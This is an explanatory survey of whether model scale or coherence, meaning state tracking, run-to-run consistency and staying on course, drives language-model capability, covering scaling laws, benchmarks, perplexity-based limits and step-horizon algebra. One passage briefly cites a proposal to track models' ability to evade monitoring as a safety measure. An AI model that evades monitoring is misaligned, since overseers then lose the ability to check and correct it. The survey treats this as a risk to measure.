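# Scale or coherence: what determines the capability and precision of frontier language models

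## What the two views say, and what their terms mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Over the years, developers have made these models larger and trained them on more text with more computing power, and over the same period the models have become far more capable. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from that growth. They also disagree about whether a model's size and test scores can predict its coherence, the usual word for how well it keeps track of where it is in long work, gives the same right answer each time and sticks to the task until the end.

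A small task can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a model is given the numbers 17, −4, 32, −9 and 6, one at a time, and asked for the total so far after each. The right answers are 17, 13, 45, 36 and 42. The additions are easy, but the model needs each total to compute the next. If it writes 35 instead of 36, every later total will be off by one, even if it adds correctly from then on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* because it needs no planning and hardly any knowledge, so any errors come from carrying out the steps.

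### The vocabulary of a running sum

The total so far is the *state* of this task, meaning the information the model must carry forward correctly. In other work the state might be a plan, a list of files already changed, or a promise made to a customer. Each addition is a *step*, or one update of the state. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps a model carries out correctly, and Sinha and colleagues measure it regardless of whether the state was right before each step. For example, if a model wrote 35 instead of 36 and then added 6 to get 41, its last step counts as correct even though the total is wrong.

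A model's *step horizon* is the number of steps it can carry out without error at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead uses a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

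While the model works out the 36, the 45 has to be in the *context window*, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, including its own earlier answers. If the 45 is missing, the model can still add up the list again, provided the list is there. The model's *parameters* are the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. They hold whatever the model has learned about addition in general, but not today's total.

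*Training compute* is the computing power that developers use to set the parameters. *Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute, which tend to grow together. *Test-time compute* is the computing power that a model uses while answering. Most of it is used for written reasoning before the answer; for example, the model might write out "45 − 9 = 36" before it replies. A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to write out such reasoning, usually by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs.

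Some writers use "scale" more broadly than others. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time compute as a further axis of scale. The narrower usage, which excludes test-time compute, defines the dispute more sharply, because under the broader one nearly any improvement that requires computing power counts in favor of scale.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A harness could store the running total in a file and show the model only that total and the next number. It could also pass the addition to a calculator, and the system would then produce perfect totals even if the model adds badly. Interpreting a result from a long task therefore requires asking how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the harness.

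Length causes confusion of its own, because people use "long" of three different things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, keep them apart:

- A **long task** needs many decisions or actions, whichever system attempts it.
- A **long context** belongs to the model, and is the amount of text that it can take into account at once.
- **Long-term memory** belongs to the whole system. It means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

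Any of these can occur without the others. A model with a tiny context window can add up a million numbers if its harness carries only the latest total from one step to the next. A model with an enormous window can take in a whole novel to answer one question about it, and have no record of the conversation the next day. A system that stores a user's preferred currency has long-term memory even if it never does a task longer than a single sum. A larger context window therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can do long tasks.

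### Three properties under one word

"Coherence" covers at least three properties, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because people slide between them.

*State tracking* is updating the state correctly at each step. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines it formally as applying a sequence of updates in order and working out the system's final state. Its canonical example is adding up integers. The paper sorts updates by difficulty, using variables in a computer program to illustrate. The easiest kind sets a value once and never changes it. Overwriting an old value with a new one is harder, and changing a value in terms of itself, as in "add 5 to x", is harder still. The hardest kind lets variables take their values from one another, as when two of them swap. A running total belongs with "add 5 to x" because it depends on every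 number in the list, whereas a model can report the current value of an overwritten variable from the latest assignment alone.

*Run-to-run consistency* is giving the same result when the same task is run again. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers use two measures of success over repeated tries, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k, which is the chance that all k do. If a model gets a sum right 90% of the time and its tries are independent, its pass@5 is above 99.99% and its pass^5 is about 59%. Pass@k suits someone who can check the answers and keep a good one, but someone who has to rely on every answer needs pass^k.

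*Staying on course* means keeping to a goal and a plan through a long task. A model fails to do this when it stops at the sixtieth number in a list of a hundred and reports that it has finished, or when it starts commenting on the list instead of continuing. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" mainly in this sense, to mean that actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

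A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a model always skips repeated entries when it counts a list. Asked a hundred times how many numbers are in 5, 8, 8, 3, it answers "three" every time, so it is perfectly consistent but fails to track state. Hägele and colleagues measure *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. This model scores zero, the most coherent score possible, although every answer is wrong. Another model might reach the right total on nine runs out of ten and a different wrong total each time it fails, so it mostly tracks the state but lacks consistency. A third might work to the end of a list of a thousand numbers even though it lost the correct total at the fortieth.

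*Precision*, in the sense of being exactly right every time, takes both correct state and consistency. High average accuracy does not guarantee it.

### The coherence view, premise by premise

In its modest form the coherence view is a short argument:

1. Useful work needs state that stays correct.
2. Parameter counts, amounts of training data and benchmark scores do not measure whether a model keeps its state correct.
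3. So they are insufficient measures of capability.

The premise that a model needs correct state is safest as a claim about long work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as bookkeeping or a week of changes to a large program. The need is weaker elsewhere, because translating a paragraph takes little state, an occasional contradiction does little harm in a brainstorming session, and a harness can sometimes track state for the model.

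The premise about measurement is close to true by definition for parameters and data, which are quantities of input. It is also true of many benchmarks, but not all. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a marking scheme, and it measures whatever its tasks require. Testing a model once on each of a thousand separate exam questions shows little about long work and nothing about variation between runs. Testing it five times on each of a set of day-long tasks would show a good deal about both.

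Developers also have a finer measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity in another form. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, one of the companies that train the largest models, so the modest conclusion has some support from someone with good reason to take scale seriously.

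Some people draw a stronger conclusion: coherence, and not scale, determines capability. It does not follow from the argument above. It needs the further premise that *scale does not produce coherence*. Without that premise, scale could determine capability by way of coherence, with larger models doing better work precisely because they keep better track. (Strictly, the conclusion also needs the other things scale may bring, such as knowledge or skill at a single hard step, to matter little. A model with flawless bookkeeping and no chemistry will not design a drug.)

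The two conclusions differ because something can be a poor measure of an outcome and still affect it. Two pianists who have practiced for the same number of hours may play very differently because their teachers, talent and sleep differ, but practice still affects how well they play. Similarly, two models of equal size may differ greatly in coherence because their developers trained them differently, or because only one writes out its reasoning. Size would then be a poor measure of coherence, but this would not show what happens to coherence when only size changes.

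Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. When the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same, their scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rise over time about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Perplexity is therefore an incomplete measure, since much of the improvement happens without any change in it. But better pretraining could still explain the other half of the trend, so the result is not evidence that pretraining has stopped mattering.

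The other result concerns coherence in yet another sense, whether a model's stated preferences keep a consistent order. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared 16 models and found that the largest variant was not the most coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, a "Mini" model with reasoning switched on had the best score, 74.3%, on one strict test of ordering. The paper concludes that coherence is not primarily a function of parameter count. It also notes that this is hard to read as a causal finding, because developers often make small models by distillation (training them to imitate larger ones). A small distilled model may get its orderly preferences from a large model or, as the paper conjectures, from distillation itself. Either way, its parameter count is a bad guide, and the effect of scale remains hard to isolate.

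*The Recursive Coherence Principle* (2025) comes close to the strong version. It argues that added capacity often makes models more fragile, with contradictions accumulating over time, because nothing in their structure represents their own reasoning or monitors it for coherence. The argument is about how models are built, and the works it cites for this decay date from 2016 and 2023, before reasoning models.

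An engineering undergraduate in China raises a gentler doubt in the essay *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, which treats long fiction as a stress test for language models. A supporting character who appears in chapter 3 and again in chapter 47 reads like two separate guesses at one description, whereas a good novelist would write a person who had lived through the chapters between. The student grants that larger models may do better in many cases and questions only whether size alone will produce the stability a long novel needs. The evidence is largely one reader's impressions, but the example shows how state can matter in work without numbers.

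### The scale view, weak and strong

The case for scale starts from the fact that larger models with more training data predict text better. Predicting some text, such as the final total in a ledger or the location of a character who left the room ten pages ago, requires tracking state. A model that keeps improving at prediction should therefore eventually improve at tracking state.

The *weak scale view* is only that scale improves coherence, among other things. The *strong scale view* is that scale is enough, so the remaining lapses will fade as models grow, without a separate remedy. One objection is that ledger totals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could lower its average loss for a long time without getting them right. This is a real problem for the strong view, but it is compatible with the weak view, which requires only some improvement.

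Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds something close to the strong view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this account, later training and good software draw out an ability that pretraining has already produced. But his claim is about intelligence in general, and it supports the strong scale view only if we assume that prediction also supplies coherence. Perplexity also falls when developers find more efficient training methods, so improvements in it don't come only from scale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a milder view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress.

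Most researchers who have run experiments hold a mixed view. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept a running sum going for longer, which firmly supports the scale view. But they also report that size did not prevent *self-conditioning*, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes once its own mistakes are in its context, whereas written reasoning did. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors overall, but judge that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* adds the model's architecture, the pattern of computation that connects its parameters, as a cause that neither camp's slogan mentions. Chen and colleagues report that the harness limits the length of task a system can finish more often than one might expect.

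### Capability as a product

The hot mess theory of intelligence shows how scale and coherence could both matter at once. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked with Hägele and colleagues, proposed it in 2023. It holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less coherently it tends to behave. By coherence he meant how well a single, fixed set of goals explains what the entity does, which is closest to staying on course. Five people ranked 60 animals, plants, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

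Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study, and there is good reason to treat it only as one. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He also raised the possibility that people call a clever creature incoherent because they cannot follow its plans.

More useful for the present question is a remark he made about what would follow if the theory were true. Effective capability, he suggested, is roughly a product:

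*effective capability ≈ total capability × the share of it applied coherently*

In an invented example, a model has a total capability of 100 and applies 80% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 80. Its successor has a total capability of 200 and applies only 50% coherently, so it is less coherent but has a higher effective capability of 100. If the successor applied only 30% coherently, its effective capability would be 60, and users would be right to prefer the older model. Doubling total capability raises effective capability as long as the coherent share falls by less than half.

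In this view, it makes little sense to ask which factor determines capability in general, because the answer depends on which models are compared. Among models with similar totals, the coherent share will account for most of the differences in useful work, so someone who compares only those models will conclude that coherence determines capability. Between a small model and one a thousand times its size, the difference in totals may matter far more. The formula's weakness is that it can fit any result unless someone measures the coherent share separately, because a finished task reveals only the product of the two factors. There is also some reason to doubt that the coherent share would keep falling, since developers train models to finish work and customers pay for finished work, which encourages improvement in both factors.

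### What each view predicts

The four positions lead to different expectations, and some of them can be true together.

| Position | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scale view: scale improves coherence | With the same training method, test-time compute and harness, larger models lose the state less often, vary less between runs or finish longer tasks | Larger models in the same family do no better on any of these |
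| Strong scale view: scale is enough | Remaining lapses shrink towards nothing as models grow, with no other change | A lapse persists or worsens with size, and some other change removes it |
| Modest coherence view: size, data and scores are insufficient measures | Models of similar size and similar scores differ widely in coherence | Size or scores forecast coherence closely, across developers and training methods |
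| Strong coherence view: coherence, not scale, determines capability | Coherence stays flat as models grow, and improves only when something else changes | Coherence rises with size alone |

The weak scale view and the modest coherence view are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The weak scale view does conflict with the strong coherence view, and settling that conflict requires a study that changes a model's size, holds everything else fixed and measures the effect on the state. Long-task benchmarks and workplace records usually compare finished products, which differ in size, training, reasoning and harness all at once. These comparisons can therefore seldom identify a cause, though they are good for showing that a measure is poor.

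## What scaling laws predict, and what benchmark scores leave out

Researchers derive scaling laws by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, holding almost everything else fixed, and fitting a formula to the models' pretraining loss. The laws are therefore strong evidence about how well models predict text, but only indirect evidence about coherence, because the experiments don't measure whether a model keeps its state correct.

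### The formula and its constants

To measure loss, researchers give a model a text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Loss is the average of these errors. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

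In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, provided that data and training time don't hold the model back. Ten times more parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.84. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* attributes part of the later surge in ever-larger models to this work. Two years afterwards Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that is still the usual starting point:

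*L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict text.
- *A/N^a* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and *B/D^b* is the extra loss from having finite data.

The team's fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens of text and increases a model from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion:

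*7 billion: L = 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 ≈ 2.04*

*70 billion: L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94*

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten changes only the middle term, dividing it by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The loss falls by 0.10, or 5%, and perplexity falls from 7.7 to 6.9. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.85.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, the 2020 results implied a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was trained on far more text, and it did better on a wide range of tests despite having a quarter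 of the parameters. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement to the 2020 team using small models and leaving some parameters out of the count.

Hoffmann's constants also needed correction. Also in 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published plot and got a different fit, with *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. In the example above, the gain from ten times more parameters is still 0.10, but the gain from ten times more data drops from 0.08 to 0.04. At least in this range, the estimated benefit of size depends less on the choice of constants than the estimated benefit of data does.

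### What an average can hide

In a long document, one token in every thousand might be a running total. Two models might be equal on every other token, but one gives the right total a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.5. The second model will get about half of the totals wrong, but its loss will be only 0.0007 higher. Ten times more parameters reduced the loss by roughly 150 times that amount. A bigger model could therefore have a much lower loss and still be worse at the totals. This matters a great deal in a long task, because errors on single steps compound.

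Loss also does not measure self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own mistakes on its later predictions. When researchers measure loss, the text before each prediction always comes from the real document, so the model never has to continue from its own wrong answer.

Larger models may still be good at totals. Tokens that depend on state contribute to the average, however little, so there is some reason to expect state tracking to improve with scale. But the formula doesn't predict the date or model size at which state tracking becomes reliable.

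### From loss to test scores

Forecasting a benchmark score usually takes two steps. The first predicts loss from model size and data, and the second predicts the score from loss. Loss on one body of text often predicts loss on another well. For models trained on different datasets, for example, the Kempner Institute relates one model's loss on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to another's.

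Predicting a benchmark score from loss is harder. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses scores about 25%. It may assign increasing probability to the right answers without its score changing, until those answers become more likely than the alternatives. The score can then rise quickly before levelling off near 100%. The same fall in loss may therefore raise the score on one test substantially while leaving the score on another unchanged.

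In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use pretraining compute to estimate directly the score a model can attain after the usual later training. They took about 5,000 existing results, largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026.

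"Attainable" here means the 98th percentile: 98% of models with that much compute score no higher. The researchers avoided the maximum because a few freak results would determine it. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly changed notation is

*q(z) = y₀ + H · σ(c + kz)*

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, *y₀* is the lowest score, *H* is the height of the rise, *k* sets its steepness, *c* sets its position, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*). Compute is in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. The fitting method penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud of results.

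To test whether the relation lasts, the study divided the leaderboard models into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025. It fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked each fit against the models from the next period.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOPs | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 0.828 | Mostly; the earliest curve was too low |
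| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 0.700 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 0.539 | No; newer models rose above it |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 0.535 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.563 | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is good evidence of stability, but the test is easy to pass from one side, because a curve that is much too high would have every model under it and still be off by only two points. The average error over all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that doesn't depend on compute. The paper's phrase "nearly deterministic" seems generous for the four stable benchmarks.

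In mathematics the attainable score kept rising, mainly among models with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the attainable score as a function of model size and date together. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the mathematics benchmark rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Better training has evidently made up for small size much more in competition mathematics than in stored knowledge, as one would expect if knowledge has to fit in the parameters.

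They also reduced the six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, three of which account for about 95% of the variation between models. Only one of the three rises clearly with compute. This suggests that models also differ in ways that more compute doesn't reliably improve, but nothing shows that these are differences in coherence.

Zhang and colleagues say that compute alone does not explain their curves, since developers with large budgets may also have better data and more experienced staff. Still, the results strongly suggest that scale is related to how well models track state. BBH includes puzzles in which people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with what, and some MuSR questions depend on where a character believes an object to be. Scores on both benchmarks rise with compute. But these are short, separate questions, and standard benchmark scores correlate only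 weakly with how far a model can count without a mistake.

### One number for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes its basis, *item response theory*, a statistical method that examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In a simple version, each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and

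*expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))*

A computer estimates all of these values together from the available results. Two models that never took the same test can then appear on one scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, so a model at 160 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one at 80.

On the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 154, a score newer models have since passed. Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, a change that roughly coincided with reasoning models and the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with something besides bigger pretraining contributing to the acceleration, but doesn't show how much it contributed. Epoch AI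 combines the index with estimates of training compute to work out how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better software.

The index can reflect only what its benchmarks test. If they include long agent tasks, the score partly reflects a model's ability to stay on course. It mostly doesn't reflect consistency from run to run. Suppose one model always fails the same tenth of the questions, while another fails a different tenth each time. Both score 90%, but a user could learn to avoid the first model's weak spots and couldn't do the same with the second.

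### Sizes that developers do not publish

OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, and leading developers have rarely published parameter counts for their best models since. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), they usually also keep training compute secret for competitive reasons.

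On December 4, 2026, McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

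A model's size cannot be calculated from its training compute alone, even if the compute figure is exact. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 10^26 FLOPs could train a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters on 83 trillion tokens.

Researchers who want to test the effect of size rely on open-weight families such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, whose developers release several sizes of a similar design. These families are the best evidence outsiders have, but their models are smaller and less capable than the leading ones. The smaller models in a family may also have been distilled from larger ones, which can make size look less important than it is. Any conclusion about how size affects frontier models therefore involves some extrapolation.

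### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI published more about its pretraining than leading developers normally do. On November 22, Pachocki released perplexity figures for its models and argued for using perplexity as a shared measure that could inform safety standards. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

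Many benchmarks become useless once models score near the top, but perplexity can keep falling. It also reflects gains from more efficient training, which a count of FLOPs does not capture. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from the company's codebase. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

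The slow period makes it harder to treat perplexity as a measure of general capability. Mowshowitz notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. He also warns that numbers from different model families are hard to compare, because developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is a small sample.

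Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and comparing losses with capability scores. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, so they may not match Epoch's published ones. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the main figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
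| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan himself interprets loss as tending to set a minimum for capability but not a maximum.

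GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors, and it scores 10 points above GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. That is roughly what the weak scale view predicts, though the two models also differ in other ways. Models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in scale, because reinforcement learning takes training compute of its own, and o1 and o3 use more compute when they answer. The table is therefore not evidence against scale, but it does show that pretraining loss misses a large part of what makes current models capable.

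According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and because a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. He would rather track overall capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A score for overall capability would capture the gains that loss misses, but an average over separate tasks would still be a poor measure of run-to-run consistency.

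## What mathematics says about long chains of steps

A difference in error rate that barely shows on a benchmark of short questions can determine whether a model finishes a long task. Simple algebra gives the size of this effect and underlies a well-known argument that language models are unfit for long work. Other theorems limit how much state a model can update before it has to write something down.

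### The step-horizon formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It finishes *H* steps with probability *p^H*. To find the longest task it can finish at a required success rate *s*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

*p^H = s*

*H × ln(p) = ln(s)*

*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula. For two values of step accuracy it gives these horizons, in whole steps:

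| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but it makes the horizon, the length of task a model can do, about ten times longer. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5%, then to 99.75% gains less each time on a short benchmark, but its horizon roughly doubles each time. Sinha and colleagues argue on this basis that shrinking gains on short tests needn't mean shrinking returns to scale.

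The horizon depends just as much on the required success rate. Dividing the 50% horizon by the 99% horizon cancels ln(*p*) and always gives about 69. A model that manages 69 steps at 50% success therefore manages only one at 99%, so a horizon quoted at 50% can mislead anyone who needs precision. To finish all 69 steps 99% of the time, the model could average only one error in about 6,900 steps.

The derivation assumes that step accuracy stays constant through the task and that nobody corrects an error, but neither assumption holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as the task went on, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that most of its agents' success rates fell more between short and medium tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Such declines make real horizons shorter than the formula suggests, while error correction makes them longer.

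### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this algebra to argue that *autoregressive* models, which generate one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, are "doomed". LeCun (2024) gives the argument on a slide in *Objective-Driven AI*. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls exponentially towards zero as *n* grows. He says this cannot be fixed without a major redesign. In the original thread, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce *e* but says it cannot eliminate the problem. PPC Land reports that he was still calling these models doomed in September 2025.

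His concession about training is compatible with the weak scale view, since larger models may well have a smaller *e*. "Doomed" also doesn't follow from *e* being above zero, because the chance of a correct answer depends on how *e* compares with the answer's length. If *e* were one in a billion, an answer of a million tokens would still be correct 99.9% of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every token, independent of each other and impossible to recover from. If *e* were 1%, half of all answers would be wrong by about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Models now write coherent text many pages long, so either *e* is far smaller or they recover from many of their errors.

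One objection is that tokens are not equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and suggests that errors on the rest become rare as context accumulates. If each of 1,000 tokens carried a 1% risk of error, the whole text would be correct about once in 23,000 tries. If only 90 tokens carried that risk and the rest carried none, it would be correct about 40% of the time.

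This slows the decay but doesn't remove it unless the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that it does, though they present this as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data. Their proposal seems plausible for an essay, which may depend on a few main decisions, but it fails for a running sum, where each new number adds another total to get right.

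### What error correction changes

Correction is the more general reply. Suppose a system catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm. Its effective step accuracy becomes

*p′ = p + r(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, although the model is no better at any single step.

A repair rate of 90% is optimistic for a model working alone. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help, and the share ranged from a third to two thirds depending on the model and kind of task. A rate of 52% would extend 69 steps to about 143.

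Those agents could see the results of their actions on the screen. Research surveyed by Chen and colleagues suggests that self-correction is less dependable without outside feedback and can lower accuracy. In one comparison of older models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model made far fewer errors but corrected only 16.7% of them. Correcting 16.7% of errors would extend the chain from 69 steps to 83.

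When nearly every step is already right, a checker that spoils even a small share of the correct ones can do more harm than good. For example, a checker that repairs 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps lowers accuracy slightly, from 0.99 to 0.9891.

It is often easier to find evidence of an error than to get an agent to use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any of the runs removed the faulty state. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but many of these errors were evidently detectable.

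Repair also changes how reliability varies with the length of a task. Miranda suggests modelling a system that moves between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, the chance of being on track settles at 10/11, or about 91%, however long the task. This doesn't help if the system has already sent a payment to the wrong person, but a draft or a program can be wrong for a while and still end up right.

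Software outside the model can do the checking too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle requiring over a million moves by calling the model repeatedly for each move and taking a vote. If a model is right 99% of the time and the system collects independent answers until one leads by three votes, the wrong answer wins only about once in a million decisions. But voting can't remove an error that the model makes consistently.

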